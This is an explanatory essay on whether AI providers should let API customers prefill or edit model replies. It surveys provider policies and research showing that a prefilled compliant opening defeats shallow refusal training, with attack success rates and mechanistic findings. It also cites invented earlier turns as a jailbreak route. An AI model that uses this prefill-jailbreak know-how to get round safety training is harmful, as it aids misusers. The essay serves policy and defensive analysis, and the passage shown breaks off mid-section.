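# Whether AI Providers Should Let API Customers Prefill or Edit the Model's Replies

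## What prefilling and editing replies mean, and why they weaken refusals

Companies that build large language models sell access to them mainly through chat apps and through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's own software send text to a model and get text back. Programmers and businesses more often use the API, which gives them far more control than a chat app does. Some providers, but not all, let API customers write the opening words of the model's next reply or change what the model said earlier.

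Developers mostly want to prefill or edit replies for ordinary reasons, such as getting an answer in a fixed format. The objection is about safety, because providers train their models to refuse requests for help with, say, building a weapon, and a customer who controls the first words of a reply can often get past that training. Judging how much this should worry a provider requires a rough understanding of how a model produces a reply.

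### Tokens, role markers and the customer's copy of the conversation

A language model processes text as tokens, which can be single characters, pieces of words, whole words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb of about four characters of English per token, so 100 tokens are roughly 75 words.

The model takes a sequence of tokens and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer sequence, repeating this for each token in the reply. Researchers call a model that works this way autoregressive. The model receives no information about where the tokens came from, so a word it produced is the same input as that word typed by someone else.

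To make a chat model, developers first train a base model on a huge body of text, then fine-tune it (train it further) on conversations. According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers who run downloadable models, a chat is "still just a sequence of tokens". The programmer's software holds a list of messages, each with a role: "system" for standing instructions, "user" for the person, and "assistant" for the model. A template then converts the list into one text and inserts role markers, special tokens that mark whose message is beginning and often where it ends. The markers differ between models, even those fine-tuned from the same base.

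OpenAI has published the conversation format for gpt-oss, its open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download and run). In its example, a user asks for 2 + 2, gets the answer, and then asks for 9 / 2. In the flattened text, each message begins with a start marker and the word "user" or "assistant", and finishes with an end marker. The text ends with a start marker and "assistant", and whatever the model writes next is its reply. Hugging Face warns that if the programmer leaves out that last marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

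A message that carries the assistant's marker is an assistant turn. The marker records a claim about who wrote the text, and in most API traffic the customer makes that claim. The reason is that the interface is stateless, meaning that it keeps no memory from one request to the next. Under the default in Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the customer sends the full conversation history every time, the model's own past replies included. OpenAI's *Conversation state* likewise treats each text request as independent, and has the customer pass in the earlier user and assistant messages. (Both companies also offer to keep the record themselves. OpenAI stores conversations as lasting objects, and Anthropic is testing threads that expire five minutes after their last request.)

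The record of what the model said is stored on the customer's computer. If the customer alters it before sending it back, the model receives a false history and has no memory of its own to check it against. Anthropic openly tells customers that earlier assistant messages "don't have to come from Claude". The reasoning that newer models produce before they answer is a partial exception, since OpenAI returns it to the customer in encrypted form.

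### Two kinds of access

A prefill is text that the customer writes as an assistant turn and places last in the list of messages. When Hugging Face's software joins the messages into one text, it leaves out the marker that would end the prefill, so the model continues that message instead of starting a new one.

Suppose a shop wants to extract order numbers and dates from customers' emails as JSON, a data format that other programs can read. The shop's program expects the reply to start with an opening brace, but without guidance the model may begin with a courteous sentence, and the program fails. If the shop prefills the brace, the model will most likely continue with the first field of the data. The reply contains only the continuation, so the shop's software has to put the brace back. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, an older guide that the company has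 since replaced, recommended this trick for skipping the preamble. Anthropic's current guide uses the example of a multiple-choice question about the Latin for "ant", in which the prefill stops just before the letter of the answer and the whole reply is "C".

History editing means changing, inserting or deleting assistant turns earlier in the conversation. Suppose a travel assistant tells a user that a museum opens at nine, and the developer's software then finds that it opens at ten. The software changes the earlier turn to say ten before it passes on the user's next message. The model plans the day around ten without apologising for the mistake, because the mistake isn't in the text it receives.

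In the museum case, the list still ends with a user's message, and the model writes its reply from the first token. An edited history can make a refusal more or less likely, but it doesn't supply the opening words of the reply, as a prefill does.

### What a fixed opening does to the probabilities

Write x for everything that comes before the reply, and y₁, y₂ and so on for the tokens of the reply. The probability of a whole reply of T tokens is a product of next-token probabilities:

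p(y₁ … y_T | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁ … y_T₋₁)

Now let the customer fix the first k tokens as a prefix s. The model supplies the rest, starting from

p(yₖ₊₁ | x, s)

and the first k factors of the product have dropped out. If safety training worked mainly by making those factors tiny for harmful replies, its effect drops out with them.

In a hypothetical example, Model A starts to refuse 98% of harmful requests and always follows through. It starts to comply with the other 2%, then switches to a refusal only 5% of the time. Without a prefill, it therefore gives a harmful answer to 0.02 × 0.95, or 1.9%, of harmful requests. With a prefilled compliant opening, the rate rises to 95%, because the model can refuse only by switching partway through. Models B and C are two attempts to improve on Model A.

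| Illustrative model | Refuses at the first token | Turns back after a compliant opening | Harmful answers, no prefill | Harmful answers, with prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 5% | 1.9% | 95% |
| B (more training on the first token) | 99.8% | 5% | 0.19% | 95% |
| C (training on turning back) | 98% | 90% | 0.2% | 10% |

In tests through a chat app, B and C would seem about equally safe, and both much safer than A. Under prefill, B is no safer than A. An ordinary safety test measures the chance that a model starts to comply multiplied by the chance that it continues once it has started, while a prefill test measures only the second.

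### Shallow alignment

Some real models look a lot like A. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) named this condition shallow safety alignment in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, and they credit several other groups with noticing similar patterns. The term refers to safety training whose effect falls almost entirely on the first few tokens of a reply. In their limiting case, a model gives the first token of a harmful answer a probability of zero but, once that token is in place, gives the rest a probability of one.

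"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" compares two base models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, with their safety-trained chat versions. It tests them on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions covering 11 kinds of misuse, and uses GPT-4 to judge whether each answer is harmful. The chat models' refusals were very similar, and Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

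Qi and colleagues then started the replies of base models, which have had no safety training, with a refusal. Without this prefill, the Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions and the Gemma base model to 85.4%. When the reply had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. Even "I apologize" alone brought both down to about 14%. Base models are trained on plenty of text in which someone declines to do something and then doesn't do it, so they can continue a refusal without safety training. Safety training can therefore succeed easily by making the first few words of a refusal likely and leaving everything after them unchanged.

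To test whether the chat models had taken this shortcut, the researchers had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5-Turbo (one that no longer refused) write a harmful answer to each of the 330 instructions. At each position in an answer, they gave the chat model and its base model the instruction and the answer so far, and compared their predictions for the next token. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for two probability distributions P and Q adds up P × log(P/Q) over all possible tokens and equals zero when the two are identical. In both the Llama and the Gemma pair, the divergence was high over the first few tokens and much lower after that, so a few words into a harmful answer, the safety-trained model's predictions were similar to the base model's.

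Llama-2-7B-Chat's behaviour matched when Qi and colleagues began its replies with the first tokens of those harmful answers and let it finish. The attack success rate, meaning the share of the 330 instructions that yielded an answer GPT-4 judged harmful, rose from near zero with no prefill to 42.1% with five prefilled tokens, 51.5% with ten and 57.0% with forty. Most of the rise came with the first five tokens. Even with forty, the model gave no harmful answer to more than four in ten instructions, so its training had some effect beyond the opening tokens, though perhaps not a large one, since the base model's own rate was 68.6%.

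Why would training stop so early? Part of the answer, in Qi and colleagues' account, lies in the examples. People who write model answers for training don't write half of a harmful reply and then refuse. In reinforcement learning the model trains on scores for its own replies, and a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening to lose points for. (Their remedy was to train on just such unnatural, half-harmful examples.)

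Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a reason based on how training works. They took 256 harmful instructions, each with one refusal and one harmful answer, and measured how much probability the Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B base models gave to each next token. For both kinds of answer, the probability rose sharply after the first few positions and stayed high. Once a reply has begun as a refusal or a harmful answer, the base model can already predict fairly confidently how it continues. Training adjusts a model in proportion to how wrong its predictions are, so the later tokens of a refusal, which the base model already predicts well, change it little. The formal proof assumes near-certainty, and the researchers claim only a looser version for real text, where a probability of 0.5 for the exact next token is already high. *Rethinking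 Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) offers a related explanation, that the training signal weakens at later positions. The analysis in *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still starts from the diagnosis that these two papers try to explain.

### Inside a model that has just been prefilled

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026), a July 2026 preprint by an independent researcher, found that a model given a compliant opening still registers that the request is harmful, at least in small models. The main experiments used four open-weight models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters (two sizes of Qwen2.5, SmolLM2 and Phi-3-mini), with further checks at 7 and 14 billion. Kwon counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase from a fixed list. A short affirmative prefill cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3% on the smallest Qwen model, and from 100%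 to zero on Phi-3-mini. A reply without a refusal phrase might still be useless to a misuser, so Kwon also read a sample of 50 replies from the small Qwen model. Of the 48 that did not refuse, 45 had harmful content.

Kwon then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations at the last token of the request and scores how harmful the request appears. The requests that the prefilled models went on to answer scored between 0.91 and 0.98 on average, about the same as the requests they refused without a prefill. Harmless requests scored close to zero on the one model for which Kwon reports the comparison. As Kwon points out, a prefill cannot change these scores, because it comes after the request and later tokens do not affect what the model computed over earlier ones. The probe still shows that the signal was strong on the requests where the models complied.

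To find which part of the reply determines whether the model refuses, Kwon intervened on the activations of the smallest Qwen model while it answered 100 prefilled harmful requests. The first intervention added the "this is harmful" signal back in at chosen positions within a window covering the prefill and the next 18 tokens. Adding it over the first half of the window, which ended about seven tokens after the prefill, restored 42% of refusals, about as many as adding it over the whole window (41%). Adding it over the second half restored only 6%, even at double strength. Some of the recovery came simply from disturbing the activations. In a closely related run, the harm signal restored 48% of refusals, and a random signal of the same size restored 14%.

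A second intervention worked better. Kwon calculated the difference between the model's average internal state while refusing and while complying under a prefill, then added it to the early part of the reply on 100 requests not used in the calculation. Refusals rose from about zero to 74%, while a random signal of equal size restored none. With Phi-3-mini, the refusal rate was 69% against 2%. On harmless requests, the intervention raised refusals only from 12% to 18%, so it did not simply make the model refuse everything.

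The remaining question is whether the prefill switches off a safety mechanism or the model just continues the text in front of it. Kwon blocked the attention links through which the early part of the reply draws on the prefill, and also tried this on the Qwen base model, which has no safety training to switch off. Harmful content in the base model's replies fell from 64% to 25%, while cutting an equal amount of attention to other parts of the text left it at 64%. This fits Lyu and colleagues' measurements. A compliant opening influences the reply mostly in the way any opening influences the text that follows, and Kwon found only a small learned tendency towards refusal on top of that.

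It is uncertain how far these findings apply to the models that providers sell. Kwon ran the full set of interventions on only two models, the larger with 3.8 billion parameters. The prefill also weakened refusals somewhat less in larger models. With the prefill, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen still refused 24% of harmful requests, and a heavily safety-trained Phi-3 with 14 billion parameters refused 15%. In the safety-trained 7-billion-parameter model, cutting attention to the prefill did not cleanly restore refusals. Kwon did not test any model as large as the leading commercial ones, which have had far more safety training.

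## What model providers allow today

Whether a customer can prefill a commercial model depends on how the provider's server handles a request whose last message is an assistant turn. Some servers reject the request with an error. Others leave the last message open and let the model continue it, which is prefill. A server can also treat the message as a finished reply and have the model write a new one after it.

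It is obvious when an API rejects a prefill with an error, but people often mistake a new reply for a continuation of the prefill, because in both cases the request succeeds and the returned text may follow on sensibly. In a new reply, however, the model chooses its own first token, and the customer's text can influence that choice only as an edited history does.

A developer can use a harmless test to check whether a model continues a prefilled reply or writes a new one. The developer ends the request with the assistant turn "The capital of Australia is Canb". If the model continues the text, it will most likely return "erra". Otherwise, it will start a new sentence.

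### OpenAI, and the claim that Azure accepts prefill

Customers of OpenAI's API can end a chat request with an assistant message, but the model writes a new reply instead of continuing that message. In *Assistant prompt is ignored when generating completions*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a programmer who wanted code from GPT-4o ended the request with an assistant message containing a single angle bracket. The reply began with another angle bracket. Another user explained that an assistant message counts only as history, because the server adds its own opening for the assistant after whatever the customer sends. A programmer in a different thread, *Can the API continue generation exactly after the last assistant message*, got the same answer. That programmer had also tried adding a user message that said "Continue", but the results were inconsistent and repeated text from the beginning.

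These are users' reports, but they are consistent with a post in *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI* saying that, for safety reasons, OpenAI has no plans to allow prefill. Kien Do, a software developer at the security vendor Trend Micro, attributes the post to an OpenAI engineer.

The confusion arises partly because a new reply can look like a continuation. In a GitHub thread about adding prefill for OpenAI models to a code library, a collaborator told the programmer RaoulDrake that the model sometimes seemed to carry on from the final assistant message but often didn't. A model given half a sentence marked as its own may well finish it in a new reply. The problem isn't unique to OpenAI. *Prefill assistant response* (scblaze, 2025) reports that the language model built into version 137 of Google's Chrome browser always began a new sentence when a developer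 gave it a partial one.

Microsoft Azure also sells access to OpenAI's models. Do lists it as accepting prefill "via proxy" (an intermediate server that passes requests on), based on tests with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Each model received 420 requests for malicious code or for its confidential system prompt, many of them with invented earlier turns as well as a prefill. Do's scanner counted 6 successful attacks on GPT-4o and 2 on GPT-4o-mini. Do takes this to mean the models accept the prefill but may then backtrack.

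It could equally mean that there was no prefill to backtrack from. One GPT-4o exchange that Do prints supports this reading. The final assistant message opened a JSON object and its first field, and the reply began with another opening brace and a differently named field. A continuation would have started inside the open field. One example isn't conclusive, and the proxy may have changed the request. Still, Do's tests show only that Azure didn't reject the message. Do also lists OpenAI's own API as blocking prefill, but cites only the forum post and tested no model there, so the entries for OpenAI and Azure may describe the same behaviour.

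### How Anthropic dropped prefill

For years Anthropic encouraged prefill. Its older guide called prefill a "powerful technique" and also recommended it for keeping the model in character during role-play. According to its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Anthropic extended prefill in January 2025 to requests that use tools, which are functions in the customer's software that the model can call. But by September 2025, Anthropic was telling customers that prefill didn't work with extended thinking, the mode in which Claude reasons before it answers.

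Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 without support for prefill. The Chinese edition of its launch notes, *Claude 4.6 的新功能*, lists the removal as a breaking change, meaning one that can stop customers' existing software from working. Anthropic suggested replacements in the notes but gave no reason for the removal.

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, its current guide for developers, explains that a request ending with a prefilled assistant message now returns a 400 error, the standard web code for an invalid request, on Claude 4.6 models, Claude Mythos Preview (a restricted model announced in April 2026) and later models. Anthropic's stated reason is that Claude's intelligence and its ability to follow instructions have improved, so that "most use cases of prefill no longer require it". Earlier models still accept prefill, and customers can still put assistant messages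 elsewhere in the conversation.

Anthropic then offers a substitute for each use of prefilling. For a fixed format, it recommends structured outputs, a feature that forces the reply to fit a format the customer specifies. This feature came out of beta on 29 January 2026, a week before Opus 4.6 appeared. To avoid a preamble, the customer can put an instruction in the system prompt and delete any preamble that still appears. If a reply breaks off, the customer can quote its last words in a user message and ask Claude to continue. Reminders that developers used to prefill in long conversations can go in the user's turn.

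In one item on the list, Anthropic acknowledges that customers used prefill to get around unnecessary refusals, and says Claude is "much better at appropriate refusals now". This is the closest the explanation comes to safety, and it concerns Claude refusing too much. Do interprets the removal as a defence against misuse, but Anthropic gives no safety reason for it.

Anthropic may also have had a technical reason for removing prefill. Reasoning is always on in its newest models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, so prefill wouldn't work on them if the old restriction on combining it with reasoning still held. This can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic also removed prefill from Opus 4.6, which didn't require reasoning on every request.

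Since the change applies only to newer models, prefill is disappearing from Anthropic's API as the company retires the older ones. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 in June 2026 and Opus 4.1 in August, and set 30 November as the retirement date for Sonnet 4.5. Haiku 4.5 is the only model older than the 4.6 generation that Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* lists as current. Its successor, Haiku 5.5, came out in October, and Anthropic warned customers that prefilling its replies can return an error.

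### The same model on different hosts

Customers can also reach Claude through cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. For Claude 4.6 and later, the ban on prefill seems to apply wherever the model runs. In March 2026, a Japanese developer reported a test on Bedrock, Amazon's model-hosting service, in *Bedrock (Claude 4.6) 環境における pre-fill 廃止と代替手段の整理*. Code that prefilled an opening bracket worked with Claude Sonnet 4.5 but failed with Sonnet 4.6, returning a 400 error and a message that the conversation "must end with a user message". The code worked again when the developer switched back to Sonnet 4.5.

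A user on Google's developer forum posted the same error message in June, in *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable* (2026), and complained that more than 70% of requests were failing in Antigravity, Google's coding tool. Nothing suggests that the user was trying to prefill. Software that runs a model through many steps can send a conversation that happens to end with an assistant message, and a server that rejects prefill will reject that too.

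Some software makers have worked around the problem. Agno, which makes a toolkit for building AI agents, announced in *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) that its software now adds a user message whenever a conversation with one of these models ends in an assistant turn. This prevents the error, but Claude then writes a new reply instead of continuing the prefilled one. A developer who sees only that the request succeeded could easily conclude that prefill works.

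With older Claude models, access to prefill can depend more on the host. Anthropic retired Claude Haiku 3.5 from its own API in February 2026, but the model stayed available on Bedrock and Google Cloud. Customers can therefore keep using prefill on some models after Anthropic retires them, at least for a while.

A host's documentation can also lag behind its models. AWS's *Anthropic Claude Messages API* tells Amazon Bedrock customers that if the final message is an assistant turn, Claude will continue directly from it. That passage was still in the guide in late August 2026, six months after the release of the first Claude model that rejects such requests.

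Bedrock has no single rule on prefilling. AWS recommends prefilling an opening brace with its Nova models to get JSON without a preamble. When Do tried prefilling DeepSeek-R1 and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on Bedrock, both returned an error with the message that the last turn must be the user's. Do describes all of Bedrock as blocking prefill, but AWS's guidance and the Japanese developer's test contradict this.

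DeepSeek-R1 and Llama are open-weight models, so anyone who downloads them can prefill their replies, regardless of what Bedrock allows. Companies that host open-weight models differ in their support for prefilling. Groq, which runs such models on its own chips, shows customers how to prefill Llama 3.3 70B so that its reply starts inside a block of Python code. A customer of Nebius, a competing host, requested the feature in *Ability to continue last message in /chat/completions / prefill response* because Nebius's chat service didn't continue a final assistant message. Nebius had marked the request "In Review".

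Programs for running models on one's own machines generally allow prefill, but not always by default. Hugging Face's software continues the last message if the programmer asks it to. vLLM, a popular server program, has a similar setting in each request, and a caller who leaves it off may get a new reply instead of a continuation.

### Provider by provider

The last column of the table covers the encrypted or signed record of a model's reasoning that customers send back with later requests. Anthropic calls each piece of this record a thinking block. "Not checked" marks a point that still needs checking against the provider's documentation. Entries based on a user's or vendor's report either name the source or are described as reports.

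| Provider or host | Prefill of the final turn | Editing of earlier assistant turns | Editing around reasoning (December 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No: accepts the message, but users report that the model writes a new reply | Yes | Reasoning comes back encrypted; effect of editing the text around it not checked |
| Anthropic | Error on Claude 4.6, Mythos Preview and later; earlier models continue the message | Yes | Newest models can return an error if text before a thinking block has changed |
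| Google (Gemini) | Not checked; Do reports that the server accepts it | Not checked | Not checked |
| Google Cloud (Claude) | Error on 4.6 and later, according to Agno; Do reports that Sonnet 4 accepted it | Not checked | Not checked |
| Amazon Bedrock | Varies by model: yes for Nova and Claude Sonnet 4.5, error for Claude 4.6; Do reports errors for Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | Error if any message has changed, according to AWS (disputed) |
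| Microsoft Azure (OpenAI models) | Unconfirmed: Do reports that the server accepts it, but not clearly that the model continues it | Not checked | Not checked |
| DeepSeek | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Mistral | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| OpenRouter (passes requests to many providers) | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
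| Groq (open-weight models) | Yes | Not checked | Not checked |
| Nebius (open-weight models) | No, according to an undated customer request | Not checked | Not checked |
| Self-hosted software | Yes, though the caller may have to switch it on | Yes | Yes, since the operator controls the whole text |

Customers can write assistant turns into conversations that OpenAI stores. In *`responses` corrupts previous conversations `assistant` item*, a user created a stored conversation, added a hard-coded assistant message, and received confirmation that the message was part of the record. A conversation stored by the provider may therefore contain assistant messages that the model didn't write.

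Providers have begun to check for edits in conversations that include the model's reasoning. With Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, Anthropic began checking whether anything before a thinking block had changed. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, that model's thinking blocks are also tied to the conversation.

Sources disagree about how strict the check is on Bedrock. AWS's *Inference using Converse API* describes the signature on a reasoning block as a hash (a short fingerprint computed from a text) of all the messages in the conversation, and warns that changing any of them causes an error. Classmethod (2026), a Japanese technology company that investigated a failure on Bedrock, describes the signature as proof that Claude produced the block. If so, a customer could edit the surrounding messages as long as the block stayed intact. Anthropic's release notes support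 Classmethod's account for older Claude models, since they present the check on earlier text as new in Fable 5.1. But AWS may run a stricter check of its own, which a developer could test by changing one word in an earlier message and resending the conversation.

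## The case for rejecting prefill for every customer

Anthropic gave no safety reason when it removed prefill. People at OpenAI have given one for not allowing it.

The first explanation came up in a September 2024 forum thread, *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*. A programmer had noticed OpenAI adding a sentence about the model's knowledge cutoff to developers' system messages. A staff member confirmed this for GPT-4o mini, admitted that the company should have documented it, and said OpenAI's general philosophy was to give API customers "more power and control, even if that means the power to make mistakes". Another developer asked whether customers could therefore expect prefill.

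Developers could not prefill replies from OpenAI's models. An OpenAI staff member called prefill "super nice for prompt engineering" and wished the company could release it, but said it was so effective that it "gets around some of our policy/safety training". OpenAI was therefore making an exception to its own rule of developer control. The statement appeared on the company's forum, ten posts after one dated 8 September 2024. The staff member wrote as "we", so the post is a semi-official explanation, though not a published policy.

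The developers in the thread were sympathetic but disappointed. One pointed out that Claude allowed prefill and claimed that prefilling a compliant opening didn't easily sway it. Another said they missed OpenAI's older Completions models, which also allowed prefill.

### What Ted Sanders asked Anthropic to do

A few months later, the Anthropic employee evhub asked readers of LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, what Anthropic should do differently (*evhub's Shortform*). Most answers concerned large matters, such as whether the company should support stricter regulation or stop building more capable models. Ted Sanders, who works at OpenAI, suggested disabling prefill in Anthropic's API, which he considered a small, concrete and feasible change.

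Sanders probably wrote this shortly before 3 February 2025, when Anthropic announced its Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that screen for harmful content. An Anthropic reply to him begins "I can say now" and gives those classifiers as one reason for allowing prefill. He described OpenAI's practice as an insider but labelled the proposal "Just my opinion", so OpenAI wasn't offering Anthropic a deal. He may also have written the forum post, in which case both statements are one person's account of OpenAI's reasons.

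His argument has four steps, of which he leaves the second partly implicit:

1. As far as Sanders knows, no model resists prefill perfectly, and that includes Claude.
2. Customers love the extra control, so a provider that offers prefill has an edge over one that doesn't.
3. While some providers offer it, the rest are under pressure to follow. The longer this goes on, the likelier it is that "everyone gives up and serves models in less safe configurations".
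4. If all the major providers refused, they could settle into what Sanders called a plausible "race to top" equilibrium, in which models are safer and no provider has a reason to break ranks.

The phrase "race to the top" suited its audience, since another participant in the discussion associated it with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

Some evidence supports the second step. In *OpenAI Raw Prompting/Response Prefixing*, a developer asked OpenAI for a way to supply the start of a reply and gave Claude's prefill as an example. Some customers had noticed the difference, but neither this request nor the complaints in the other thread show that anyone switched providers.

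Sanders also said he was very open to the argument that prefill doesn't meaningfully add to the harm people can do with other jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safety training). If that is true, the rest of his argument matters little, because refusing prefill to everyone would take a useful tool from honest customers while misusers switched to another method. Readers' votes went against the proposal, and Sanders added a line asking why.

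His proposal covered only prefill. He didn't ask Anthropic to forbid history editing, which OpenAI itself allows.

### Why the rule is easy to enforce and check

Rejecting prefill is appealing partly because it is simple to enforce. If the last message in a request has the role "assistant", the server returns an error before running the model. The server doesn't have to decide whether the request is harmful or what the customer intends. It treats identical requests identically, and the same few lines of code work for the next model.

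Training a model to resist prefill gives a much less certain result. To show with 95% confidence that its model gives in to a compliant opening less than once in 1,000 attempts, a company would need about 3,000 attempts without a failure. A model that gave in at a rate of 1 in 1,000 would still pass all 3,000 about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Even then, the result would hold only for the kinds of opening tested, and the company would have to repeat the test for each new model.

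Monitoring requires ongoing computing, and it sometimes blocks harmless requests or misses harmful ones. The prototype described in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) refused too many requests and needed a lot of extra computing. An updated version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38% and needed a moderate amount of extra computing. Those drawbacks are small, but a check on message order needs almost no computing and can't misjudge content because it doesn't evaluate it.

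Outsiders can also verify that a provider blocks prefill. Anyone with an API account can send a harmless request that ends with an assistant message and see whether it fails. OpenAI's method is a little harder to inspect, because the request succeeds and the tester has to judge whether the returned text continues the message. Either way, a rival or a regulator could test a provider's models in an afternoon. This matters for Sanders's proposal because companies are more likely to follow a common rule if they can see whether the others do.

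However, a customer can still pass the check by inventing a series of compliant replies from the model and ending with a user message. The rule also blocks harmless prefills along with misuse, such as when a shop prefills an opening brace. It can even catch developers who never meant to prefill anything, which is why Agno had to change its toolkit. The check takes the provider little work partly because programmers at other companies have to make the repairs.

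### Whether a common refusal would hold

In game theory, an equilibrium is a situation in which no party can do better by changing only its own behaviour. Whether a refusal by all providers to allow prefill is an equilibrium depends on what a provider would gain and lose by being the only one to allow it.

This example uses invented annual figures for two competing providers. If only one offers prefill, it takes $10 million of business from its rival, but it also attracts all the misusers and all the blame, which costs it $15 million. If both offer it, neither gains customers, and each bears $4 million in costs from misuse and bad publicity. The table gives one provider's result in millions of dollars a year.

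| Provider's choice | Rival refuses prefill | Rival offers prefill |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | −10 |
| Offer (offering alone costs $15 million) | −5 | −4 |
| Offer (offering alone costs $6 million) | +4 | −4 |

With the higher cost, refusal by both providers is stable, because a provider that started offering prefill would lose $5 million. But offering prefill everywhere is stable too, because a provider that stopped on its own would go from −4 to −10. Both companies would be better off if both refused, but neither can bring that about alone, so Sanders's call for the major providers to move together makes most sense here.

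With the lower cost, joint refusal isn't stable, because each provider can gain $4 million by offering prefill while the other refuses. Sanders's premise that customers love prefill is by itself a reason for a provider to offer it, so his argument also requires that offering it alone be very expensive. That isn't guaranteed, because most of the damage from misuse falls on the public and not on the company whose model helped. Strong publicity or legal liability could make the company bear some of that damage.

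Providers that refuse prefill seem to have fared better since then than Sanders feared. From September 2024 at the latest until February 2026, Anthropic offered and recommended prefill, and OpenAI still didn't add it. Anthropic then moved towards OpenAI's position, starting with Opus 4.6, and O'Reilly's *Don't Blame the Model* now says that developers using chat APIs "usually cannot prefill a model's response".

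Sanders welcomed the change to Opus 4.6 in a one-line comment but didn't discuss the reason for it. Anthropic's explanation doesn't suggest that his proposal played a part. If the company is right that most customers no longer need prefill, the $10 million in the table has shrunk. Companies could then keep refusing prefill without coordinating, because few customers would leave over it. But if developers found a valuable use for prefill that structured outputs couldn't replace, the pressure Sanders described would return.

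Providers' refusal of prefill is also far from complete. Prefill still works with Claude Haiku 4.5, as the software developer Simon Willison notes, and Amazon and Groq still encourage it for some of the models they host. Two of the best-known companies have stopped accepting it, or are stopping as their older models retire, but they are not "all the major model providers".

The exceptions matter because a misuser who needs prefill will go to a provider that allows it. Sanders made a similar argument in another proposal in the same discussion, which urged AI companies to share information about fraudsters and other bad actors. He wrote that the industry is "only as strong as the weakest link", and imagined ten providers, nine with strong controls and one that lets bad actors use its API to train harmful AI. In his example, the harmful AI still gets trained.

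Misusers can always get prefill by running an open-weight model themselves, and nobody can withdraw it from a model that people have already downloaded. If all hosted services refused prefill, they would therefore withhold only the extra help their models could give a misuser beyond what the best open-weight models give. While that gap is wide, refusing still leaves the misuser with a weaker assistant, but the benefit shrinks as open-weight models catch up.

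### The objection that removing prefill raises long-term risk

One participant in evhub's discussion voted against Sanders's proposal, arguing first that it wasn't on the "cost-robustness pareto frontier". By this the commenter meant that a company could do something else to get the same protection against jailbreaks with fewer drawbacks, or better protection with the same drawbacks.

The commenter then argued that companies shouldn't put resistance to jailbreaks ahead of other concerns, except as practice for when models become more dangerous. Removing prefill would be poor preparation for that. The rule's simplicity then becomes a reason against it, because adding a few lines of server code gives a company almost no experience in making a model that resists manipulation.

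The commenter expected measures such as removing prefill to "net increase risks long term", even though they reduce direct harm now. The risks in question are existential, such as AI causing human extinction, and the commenter considered even harms of $30 billion a year relatively small by comparison. Companies could in principle hold themselves to a standard that covered both. But the commenter thought this would mean keeping total existential risk below roughly 0.25%, which would effectively require them to shut down, and they plainly weren't going to do that. The commenter therefore thought it made less sense to demand strict responsibility for smaller harms, especially where that got in the way of reducing the larger risk.

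The commenter doesn't explain how removing prefill would increase that risk, but the most likely way is by hindering research. Safety researchers use prefill to put a model into situations it would rarely get into by itself, such as one in which it has apparently already begun to misbehave, and then observe what it does next. A ban for every customer would take this method away from outside researchers too. The commenter also favoured giving researchers access to helpful-only models, which follow instructions without refusing, and tentatively thought it would be good for the world if companies released such models to the public.

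Abhinav Pola agreed with Sanders and called removing prefill "low-hanging fruit" for taking a method away from automated jailbreaking. That is a claim about how easy the measure would be, not about its long-term effects. Pola's evidence was a small experiment in which many invented earlier turns made Claude 3.5 Sonnet refuse far less often. A ban on prefilling the final turn would not have prevented that.

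The commenter's own exceptions offer a better answer to the objection. The commenter accepted that companies would probably need strong protection against jailbreaks once models became somewhat better at helping people make biological weapons. Models have improved a great deal since early 2025, so this exception matters more now. The commenter also thought that strong protection combined with helpful-only access for researchers would probably pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. If the long-term harm of removing prefill comes mainly from lost research, a company could avoid most of it by letting approved researchers keep their access. That would answer the objection, but the company would no longer be refusing prefill to every customer.

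## The case for offering prefill to developers

Reserving prefill for approved researchers would not help developers who prefill an opening brace to get replies that their software can read.

Supporters argue that prefill gives developers certainty about how a reply begins. An instruction to reply only in JSON makes an opening brace likely, but a prefilled brace is always there because the customer wrote it. Prefill also takes little work, since the customer adds a few characters to the request, with no set-up and no second call to the model. The same method works on any text, including a Python function, a line of dialogue or the second half of an essay, so developers don't have to wait for the provider to build a feature for each. Anthropic once told customers that when Claude wasn't performing as expected, a few prefilled sentences could "vastly improve" the results.

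How much developers lose without prefill depends on the replacements, and these work much better for some uses than for others.

### Fixing a format

Suppose a shop wants the product name and current price from a supplier's message. In simplified code, the prefill version looks like this:

```
text = "The Alder desk lamp is now £34.50, down from £42."
task = "Give the product's name and current price as JSON. " + text

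opening = '{"name": "'
rest    = ask(task, prefill=opening)
record  = parse(opening + rest)
```

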